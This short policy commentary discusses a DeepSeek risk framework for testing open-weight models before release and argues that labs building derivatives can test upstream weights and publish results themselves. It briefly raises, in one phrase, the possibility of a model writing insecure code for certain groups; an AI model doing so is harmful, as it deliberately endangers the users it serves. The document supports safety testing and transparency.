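DeepSeek published a risk framework in December 2026 that requires it to test models without the safeguards of its online service before releasing their weights. This is the right test condition for anyone building a derivative. But TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists only cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as subjects of the tests, not political censorship or insecure code written for certain groups. The tests will help other labs only if DeepSeek publishes the results.

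A second lab already has the upstream weights, so it can test them before the added training and publish the results with those for the derivative, without waiting for the upstream developer. For anything it didn't test, it can state that it doesn't know. Because upstream developers have published so few results, a derivative's model card could often be the first public report of how safe the original model was.
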